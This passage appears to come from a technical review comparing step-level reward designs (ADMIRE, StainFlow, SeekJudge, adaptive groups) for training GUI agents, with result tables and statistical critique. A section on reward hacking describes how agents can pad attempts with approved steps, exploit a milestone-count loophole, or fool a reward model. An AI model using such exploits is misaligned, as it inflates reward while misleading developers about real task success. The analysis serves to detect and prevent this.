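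| Design | Search (purchase run) | "Buy now" (purchase run) | Scroll (speakers run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step score added | +0.97 | +0.97 | −1.30 |
| Separate step advantage | +0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| ADMIRE | +0.32 | +0.49 | −1.26 |

Two of the designs reinforce the forbidden purchase. With the average, the rewards differ by at most 0.07, but GRPO divides by a standard deviation of only 0.031, which turns these small differences into large advantages. The runs that make the purchase are the least bad failures, so every step in them is reinforced. SeekJudge's real trajectory score might rank these attempts differently, but the mistakes in the top-ranked failure would still be reinforced along with its good steps.

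ADMIRE reinforces "Buy now" because it comes after three milestones, when partial credit is above the group's average. If k were the attempt's total instead, the advantage would fall to +0.19 but stay positive.

Of these designs, only the separate step advantage discourages the purchase, but if the critic approved "Buy now", nothing in this group would correct the mistake. This is a serious weakness because critics such as SeekJudge-9B miss two thirds of the wrong steps in hard trajectories.

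ADMIRE also can't reward progress on a task the agent has never succeeded at, because it has no milestones for that task. Milestones existed for 83.8% of tasks after 100 epochs and 92.7% at the end of training. The remaining 7.3%, probably the hardest tasks, never had any.

### Rewarding a change in progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best, a policy being the agent's way of choosing actions. Their method is called potential-based shaping. Let Φ(s), the potential, measure progress in state s, for example as the share of subgoals completed. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

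F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, F is simply the change in progress. Over an attempt with T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential has to be 0 once the attempt is over. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did, so they can't make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

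Rewarding an agent for its level of progress at every step lets it earn reward without making progress. An agent that has completed half of the subgoals and then scrolls for ten steps would earn 10 × 0.5 = 5 for scrolling, but it would earn 0 if it were rewarded for changes in progress. ADMIRE's k/K is a level, and so is the part of StainFlow's score that depends on which entities are visible. Web-Shepherd's checklist score is also a level, so a developer who wanted to train with it could subtract the previous step's score.

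It also matters that the potential is 0 at the end of the attempt, because otherwise training can favor a strategy that never completes the task. Suppose one strategy always completes 75% of the subgoals but never the task, while another completes the task 30% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If the agent keeps its final progress as a reward, the first strategy earns 0.75 and the second averages 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6, because a success earns 1 for the outcome and 1 for full progress. Setting the final potential to 0 cancels the progress reward, so the first strategy earns 0 and the second averages 0.3.

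The proof also assumes that the potential depends only on the state and that the agent maximizes expected discounted reward, the objective Hu and colleagues give for GUI agents. GRPO's group normalization departs from this in several ways.

Proper shaping rewards have no effect in GRPO if a developer adds them to each attempt's total with γ at 1. Every attempt starts from the same state, so each total changes by the same −Φ(s₀), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean. A group of four failures therefore still provides no learning signal. To learn from failures with a trajectory-level reward, the developer has to let the agent keep some credit for its final progress, which gives up the guarantee that shaping won't change the optimal policy.

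Designs that standardize each step's score separately don't add up the rewards that follow a step, so later gains can't cancel earlier losses. For example, going back from the $79 pair might lower measured progress before the next click raises it again. Summing rewards over the attempt would offset that loss, but with a step-level advantage, going back keeps its low score even though the agent needed to do it.

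Dividing by the standard deviation also makes how much a step adds to the advantage depend on the other attempts in its group. A score of 1 added 0.59 in the group with one success and 0.63 in the group with none. This difference is small, but the effect was much larger for the average step score, where gaps of a few hundredths alone determined the advantages when all the attempts had failed.

Normalization reduces the incentive to linger. It subtracts the group's average score, so lingering gets a positive advantage only if its score is above that average. In the speakers run, scrolling earned partial credit from ADMIRE at every step but still got a negative advantage. An agent that lingers after three milestones could still get a positive advantage.

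### How a failure can earn more than a success

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The simplest way to do this with step scores is to take more steps. Suppose a critic gives 1 to every step it approves, and the developer adds up these scores and the outcome reward. A failed attempt with twenty approved steps earns

20 × 1 + 0 = 20,

while a successful attempt with five approved steps earns

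5 × 1 + 1 = 6.

If GRPO compares these two attempts, the failure gets an advantage of +1 and the success gets −1. Twenty reasonable-looking checks of product pages would be enough to cause this, even if the critic scored every step correctly.

The four designs handle this case differently:

- *ClawGUI*'s formula doesn't prevent it by itself. If the step scores are summed at full size, the failure wins.
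- SeekJudge's average prevents it. A failure with a trajectory score of 0 can earn at most 0.3, and a success with a score of 1 earns at least 0.7. Wan and colleagues chose the average so that longer attempts would earn nothing extra.
- The separate step advantage used by StainFlow and adaptive groups prevents it too. All 25 steps have the same score, so only the outcome counts, and the success gets +1.
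- ADMIRE prevents it as described in the text. A step in a failed attempt can earn at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, while a correctly formatted step in a success earns at least 1.

ADMIRE's pseudocode has a loophole: after the last milestone is reached, it counts every further action that matches that milestone, so the match count k can exceed the number of milestones K. In the headphone task, an agent could reach all four milestones and then click "Add to basket" eight more times. The attempt would fail because the basket held nine pairs, but k would be 12 and the last click would earn 0.3 × (12/4 + 0.45) = 1.04, more than an ordinary step in a successful attempt. Capping k at K would fix this, and the actual code may already do so.

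Averaging lets an agent dilute a mistake with harmless steps. In SeekJudge, a 0.15 penalty for a wrong action lowers the reward by 0.06 in a five-step attempt but by only 0.015 in a twenty-step attempt. Extra steps also dilute bonuses, so padding raises the reward only when the average is negative.

The separate step advantage can still reinforce steps the critic approved in failed attempts. With one success in four attempts, α = 0.5 and scores of 0 or 1, this happens whenever the critic approves fewer than about 43% of the steps in the group. This is useful if the approved step was a good search, but harmful if the agent has found an action that gets approved without helping the task.

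None of these formulas can correct a critic that the agent has learned to fool. To check for this, Wan and colleagues scored every training attempt with both the reward model and OSWorld's rule-based check. If the pass rate rises faster under the reward model than under the rule-based check, the agent may be learning to exploit the reward model's errors. Over 75 training steps, averaged over three sets of desktop tasks, the pass rates changed as follows.

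| Reward used in training | Rise according to the reward model | Rise according to the rule | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

CUAJudge judged only whole attempts, yet it had by far the largest rise that the rule-based check did not confirm, so leaving out step scores does not protect against reward hacking. The rule-based check rejects some valid results, so part of each gap could be real improvement, but this is unlikely to explain most of a 25-point gap.

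## Do step rewards make agents learn faster than success-only rewards?

Agents trained with step rewards usually succeed a few percentage points more often than agents trained on outcomes alone. Whether they learn faster is mostly unknown, because the main studies don't report how many attempts each agent needed to reach a given success rate. Step rewards may also help on new tasks, but the evidence comes from small test sets.

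### Faster learning, higher success and new tasks

A better reward could let an agent reach a given success rate in fewer attempts, finish training at a higher success rate, or do better on tasks it never trained on. A reward can bring some of these benefits without the others, as the invented success rates in this table show.

| Attempts so far | Outcome reward only | Step reward A | Step reward B |
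|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 44% | 44% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 45% | 50% |

Step reward A makes the agent learn faster but brings no lasting benefit, while B makes no difference early on but leads to higher final success. A researcher who stopped after 2,000 attempts couldn't tell them apart. Real experiments have the same problem because they are short. Hao and colleagues trained for about 70 updates and Wan and colleagues for 75, so even if step rewards are ahead at the end, outcome-only training could catch up later.

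The four most informative studies measured different things:

| Method | Learning speed | Success after training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE | Computing time per epoch | Yes | Yes, on a second benchmark |
| StainFlow | Average step reward over time | Yes | The same kinds of task with new details |
| Adaptive groups | Attempts collected per hour | Yes | No separate test set described |
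| SeekJudge | Success averaged over five points in training | Part of the same average | Yes, in the same applications |

None of the measures of speed shows whether agents need fewer attempts with step rewards. Hao and colleagues plot StainFlow's average step reward rising from about 0.5 to 0.65, but this is the reward the agent was trained on, and a rise in it doesn't show that the agent completed more tasks. For ADMIRE, Zheng and colleagues plot the share of tasks that the agent had completed at least once, but they give no matching curve for outcome-only training.

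Wan and colleagues come closest to measuring learning speed. They tested each agent after 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 updates and reported the average score, which mixes how fast an agent learns with how well it performs at the end. For example, an agent that scored 20%, 24%, 28%, 28% and 28% would average 25.6%, the same as one that learned more slowly but finished higher, with scores of 20%, 22%, 24%, 28% and 34%.

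### Milestones compared with a plain judge

Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on AndroidWorld with three kinds of reward. The first depended only on the outcome. The second was a process reward, in which GPT-4o compared the screens before and after each action and judged "yes" or "no" whether the action helped. The third was ADMIRE, which adds rewards for milestones taken from the agent's own successful attempts. They also tested the agents on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short simulated-app exercises not used in training.

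| Reward | 3B agent, AndroidWorld | 3B agent, MobileMiniWob++ | 7B agent, AndroidWorld | 7B agent, MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Plain judge | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

ADMIRE did best in every column. Each agent solved five more of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks with ADMIRE than with outcome reward. With the plain judge, the 3B agent solved one more task than with outcome reward, and the 7B agent solved four fewer.

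The clearest difference on new tasks is on MobileMiniWob++ (last column), where training on outcomes alone made the 7B agent worse but ADMIRE made it better. The gap is 10 points, or about nine tasks. For the 3B agent it is only two points, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

Step rewards should help most on hard tasks, where an agent often fails every attempt and the outcome provides no signal. Zheng and colleagues report that the 7B agent completed 14.3% of the hard tasks before training, 9.5% after outcome-only training and 19.0% after training with ADMIRE. These percentages fit three, two and four completed tasks out of 21, and a difference of one or two tasks can't support their conclusion that ADMIRE is uniquely effective on long tasks.

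The outcome-only agent's percentages for easy, medium and hard tasks in the same breakdown add up to 42 completed tasks, but its overall score of 39.7% corresponds to 46. ADMIRE's total is 51 by either calculation. If the outcome-only figures come from two evaluations of the same agent, repeating the evaluation changed its score by four tasks, almost as much as ADMIRE's five-task lead in overall score.

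Tests of ADMIRE's reward weight provide better evidence. With no weight on the milestones, the 7B agent completed 39.7% of AndroidWorld tasks. Zheng and colleagues report that success was consistently higher for weights between 0.3 and 0.75, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky training run. Success dropped at 0.9, probably because the milestones began to outweigh the final goal.

They also replaced the adaptive milestones with a fixed list written by people. With it, the 7B agent completed 41.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, three tasks fewer than with adaptive milestones and two more than with outcome reward alone. On MobileMiniWob++, the agent scored 63.0% with the fixed list, slightly better than with the adaptive one. Having a sensible list of milestones may therefore matter more than updating it.

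### The choice of training method

ADMIRE also did better than outcome reward in two text-based environments. ALFWorld simulates household chores, and WebShop simulates an online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.5B model in both environments, using GRPO and two related methods, RLOO and DAPO. The table shows the success rates on WebShop.

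| Training method | Outcome only | Plain judge | ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.0% | 51.7% | 57.0% |
| RLOO | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.3% |
| DAPO | 71.9% | 75.0% | 78.1% |

ADMIRE's milestone rewards helped with every training method, but switching from GRPO to DAPO helped more. With outcome-only rewards, the switch raised success by 21.9 points, three times the gain from adding milestones to GRPO. DAPO was designed to replace groups of attempts that all have the same outcome, which addresses part of the problem step rewards are meant to solve. But collecting replacements takes extra attempts, so an agent trained this way may not learn faster per attempt.

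### Four step rewards on the same agent

Hao and colleagues compared outcome reward alone with outcome reward plus each of four step rewards, using the same agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, on AndroidWorld. The training and test tasks shared templates but differed in names, dates and other details. In the table, the reward gap is the average step reward in successful attempts minus the average in failed ones.

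| Reward | Critic | Tasks completed (of 116) | Reward gap | Actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.3% (56) | – | 21.7 |
| Outcome only | – | 54.3% (63) | – | 21.0 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Its own model | 56.0% (65) | 0.28 | 20.5 |
| ADMIRE milestones | 9B | 56.9% (66) | 0.16 | 20.5 |
| ADMIRE milestones | 27B | 57.8% (67) | 0.22 | 20.2 |
| OS-Themis milestones | 9B | 58.6% (68) | 0.14 | 18.6 |
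| OS-Themis milestones | 27B | 60.3% (70) | 0.09 | 18.1 |
| StainFlow | 9B | 60.3% (70) | 0.37 | 18.6 |
| StainFlow | 27B | 62.3% (72) | 0.42 | 18.4 |

All four step rewards beat outcome reward, including GUI-Critic-R1, which judges each action from its immediate context. StainFlow beat outcome reward by seven tasks with the smaller critic and nine with the larger one.

The agents trained with StainFlow and OS-Themis also took about 2.5 fewer actions per attempt than the outcome-only agent. This could be a separate benefit, since an outcome reward usually gives a long success the same score as a short one. But part of the reduction may come from the extra successes, if failed attempts tend to run until the step limit.

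The table doesn't support using the reward gap to predict which reward trains better agents. OS-Themis had the smallest gap and came second, while GUI-Critic-R1 had a larger gap than either milestone method and came last among the step rewards. Hao and colleagues treat StainFlow's large gap as a sign that it recognizes genuine progress. However, a critic that gave every step the final outcome as its score would have the largest possible gap, 1, and add nothing to outcome reward.

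The comparison in this table is probably unfair to ADMIRE, because the version tested seems to lack the method's most useful part. Hao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for milestone steps and 0 for all others, whereas the original method also gives partial credit throughout a failed attempt. Removing that partial credit hurt performance more than any other change Zheng and colleagues tested.

### Step rewards on desktop tasks

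Shang and colleagues tested their adaptive-group rewards with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent trained to operate interfaces from screenshots. They trained and tested it on three OSWorld applications: Chrome, the presentation program Impress and the spreadsheet program Calc. As a second step reward, they used SeekJudge's scores in the same training formula. These are the averages over three runs:

| Reward | Chrome | Impress | Calc | Overall |
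|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Outcome only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Outcome and SeekJudge steps | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| Outcome and adaptive groups | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

Adaptive groups raised overall success by 4.1 points over outcome reward, while SeekJudge's step scores raised it by one point. Both used the same formula and agent, so the difference presumably comes from the critics' judgments. The three applications together have about 140 tasks, so 4.1 points is roughly six tasks.

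Shang and colleagues also report a single run for each method, in which adaptive groups reached 40.6% overall and outcome reward 35.7%. These figures are less reliable than the three-run averages. The single run beat the average in all 12 combinations of method and application, which suggests that it was the best of the three. For the trained agents, it scored about 5 to 6 points above the average, more than the difference between adaptive groups and outcome reward.

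### SeekJudge and new tasks

Wan and colleagues instead tested whether a critic could replace the rule-based check altogether. Their SeekJudge reward combines a score for the whole attempt with the average of its step scores. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B separately on Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks, with 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each domain. The rule-based check measured success in every case. The table gives averages over the three domains and the course of training.

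| Reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, test tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based outcome | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge did worse on the training tasks than agents trained with the rule-based reward, but better on the test tasks. A developer who looked only at the training tasks would conclude that SeekJudge slows learning. The results may have reversed because agents trained on the rule learned what it accepts on those particular tasks, which didn't carry over to others.

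On the test tasks, SeekJudge led by an average of 3.3 points (standard error 1.15) and was ahead in five of the six combinations of agent and domain. This is the strongest evidence that a reward including step scores can help on new tasks, but it doesn't show that the step scores caused the lead.

To separate their effect, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress with simpler versions of the reward.

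| Reward | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, yes or no | 43.00% | 30.43% |
| SeekJudge, yes or no | 21.08% | 35.94% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score | 24.25% | 33.62% |
| SeekJudge, continuous score and step scores | 30.06% | 38.84% |

Adding step scores to the continuous score raised test success by 5.2 points, but the full reward beat SeekJudge's plain yes-or-no verdict by only 2.9 points. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8. The 5.2-point gain is therefore suggestive, while the 2.9-point gain could easily be noise. The yes-or-no verdict, which uses no step scores, accounts for 5.5 of the 8.4 points by which the full reward beat the rule.

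The averaged step scores can only rank whole attempts. Wan and colleagues also tested a variant in which each step's score affects that step's advantage, which is closer to what people usually mean by a process reward. The table shows the change in test success from the standard SeekJudge reward.

| Agent | Chrome | Impress | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 points | +1.5 points | −10.0 points |
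| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 points | −4.6 points | +10.3 points |

The average change is −1.6 points, which is not clearly different from zero. The two changes of about 10 points go in opposite directions on the same tasks, so either the variant affects the agents very differently or the results vary more than the repeated runs suggest. With so few test tasks, a 10-point change is one or two tasks per evaluation.

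### Two less direct comparisons

Some positive results don't compare step rewards with outcome reward. *PRO-CUA* (Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that process rewards beat a rule-based reward for training web agents, with GPT-5 judging whether the agent had succeeded. But the rule compared the agent's actions with recorded ones, so the result is evidence against rewarding agents for matching a recording.

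Zheng and colleagues list GUI-Shepherd, the phone critic that Chen and colleagues trained on human labels, at 40.5% on AndroidWorld. That is 7.7 points above the 32.8% that Chen and colleagues' agent completed without a critic. Zheng and colleagues list no result for the same agent trained on outcome reward alone. In the ADMIRE experiments, outcome reward alone added 6.9 points to a 7B agent that also started at 32.8%, so most of GUI-Shepherd's gain could come from reinforcement learning in general.

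### Faster in attempts or faster in hours?

Even if step rewards reduce the number of attempts, scoring the steps takes time. Zheng and colleagues measured the average time per epoch over 150 epochs:

- Outcome reward took 167 seconds.
- ADMIRE took 188 seconds, 13% more.
- The plain GPT-4o judge took 388 seconds, 133% more.

An agent trained with ADMIRE reaches a given success rate in less time than one trained with outcome reward only if it needs at least 11% fewer epochs. With the plain judge, it would need at least 57% fewer. ADMIRE adds less time per epoch because it compares short texts instead of calling a large model at every step.

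Shang and colleagues removed most of the delay by scoring finished attempts in the background. But their critic was a 27B model judging a 7B agent, and it needed computing power that outcome-only training could have used for more attempts. A fair test of speed would give both methods the same total compute and plot success against the amount used.

### Why plain step scores sometimes lose

Zheng and colleagues directly compared step rewards with outcome reward ten times, across three agents, four environments and three training methods. The plain judge beat outcome reward in seven comparisons and lost in three, while ADMIRE beat it in all ten. Plain step scores are therefore less dependable than scores based on something the critic can check, such as a route that has already led to success, though they are not generally harmful.

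One reason is that the plain judge can approve an action that looks relevant but leads nowhere, and it does so equally in successes and failures. In the headphone task, opening one product page after another might earn a "yes" each time. The prompt also requires GPT-4o to answer "no" if there is any doubt, so opening the $79 pair to look for its returns policy could get a "no" in every attempt, which would teach the agent not to check the policy.

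Standardizing the rewards can amplify these errors, because a small weight doesn't limit the judge's influence when all attempts have the same outcome. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, the judge's scores have a weight of 0.3, and the judge answers "yes" for half of the steps. If training standardizes the rewards over all steps in the group, as ADMIRE does, a "yes" gives an advantage of +1 and a "no" gives −1, the same as success and failure would give in a group where half of the attempts succeed.

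ADMIRE's rewards are also magnified in such a group, but its milestones come from an attempt that passed the rule-based check. ADMIRE therefore gives no milestone rewards on a task the agent has never completed. A plain judge would still score every step of that task, and nothing would correct the scores if they were based on a misreading of it.

Rewards from adaptive groups are less closely tied to task success, because they depend on the critic to classify whether a subgoal served the task. But the critic does this using the whole attempt as input, and a useless subgoal lowers the reward for every action in that subgoal. The formula also keeps the outcome reward as a separate term.

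That separate term may help explain why SeekJudge's step scores produced different results in two studies. When Shang and colleagues combined the scores with an exact, rule-based outcome check, the agent did slightly better than with outcomes alone. When Wan and colleagues applied the scores to individual steps without that check, the agent didn't improve on average. More than half of the steps that SeekJudge-9B flags as wrong in hard trajectories are correct, and an exact outcome check can offset some of those errors. The studies also differ in tasks and formulas, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

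ADMIRE differs from the plain judge not only in anchoring but also in setting out the main stages of a task in advance. Knowing these stages seems to help even without a successful attempt to copy. The 7B agent completed six more AndroidWorld tasks with human-written milestones than with the plain judge, although those milestones didn't come from the agent's successes.

### How much of the gain comes from the step rewards?

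The test sets are small, and most of the leads over outcome reward amount to five to nine tasks. If two agents' results on AndroidWorld were independent samples, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, or seven to eight tasks. Testing both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Zheng and colleagues mark ADMIRE's results as significant without describing the statistical test. The consistent direction of the results is more convincing than any single lead, although researchers are less likely to publish a new reward that loses to the old one.

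ADMIRE and SeekJudge both had smaller leads over outcome reward when later papers used them as baselines for competing methods than in their developers' own papers. ADMIRE's lead fell from 4.3 points to between 2.6 and 3.4, and SeekJudge's fell from 3.3 points to 1.0. The later papers used the methods differently, so the original results aren't necessarily wrong. But results for StainFlow and adaptive groups should also be treated with caution, because so far they come only from the methods' own developers.

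Zheng and colleagues tried several milestone weights on AndroidWorld, and their main results use the one that scored best, 0.3. Hao and colleagues did the same with the weight of StainFlow's step scores. Outcome-only training has no such weight to adjust, so choosing the weight on the test benchmark gives step rewards a small advantage.

A success-only reward indicates only whether the agent completed the task. A step critic's scores also draw on its knowledge of apps and websites, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one. This can't explain all of the gain. StainFlow gained seven tasks with a 9B critic, barely larger than the 8B agent, and only two more with a 27B critic. ADMIRE's 7B agent completed 44.0% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 34.5% for GPT-4o, which wrote its milestones.

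SeekJudge also drew on about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agent, labeled by the rule-based check, which Wan and colleagues used to fit the formula for its trajectory score. When they used a formula fitted without those attempts, UI-TARS's test success rate on Impress fell from 38.84% to 36.52%, still 6.1 points higher than with the rule-based reward.

*ClawGUI* combines step rewards with GiGPO, a training algorithm that can compare individual steps even without a critic. Comparing that combination to GRPO with a yes-or-no reward would measure the effect of changing both the reward and the algorithm. To isolate the effect of the step rewards, both runs would need to use GiGPO, one with step rewards and one without.

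The GUI agents in these experiments have between 3 and 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the frontier models of 2026. On the same tasks, a stronger agent is less likely to fail every attempt, so outcome reward would give it more to learn from. But developers would probably train it on harder tasks, where outcome reward could be as uninformative as it is for small agents. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, SeekJudge's lead on test tasks was 5.1 points with UI-TARS and 1.5 points with Qwen3-VL, the stronger of the two agents. That difference could be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains carry over to frontier agents. Frontier agents also have no much stronger model to act as their critic.
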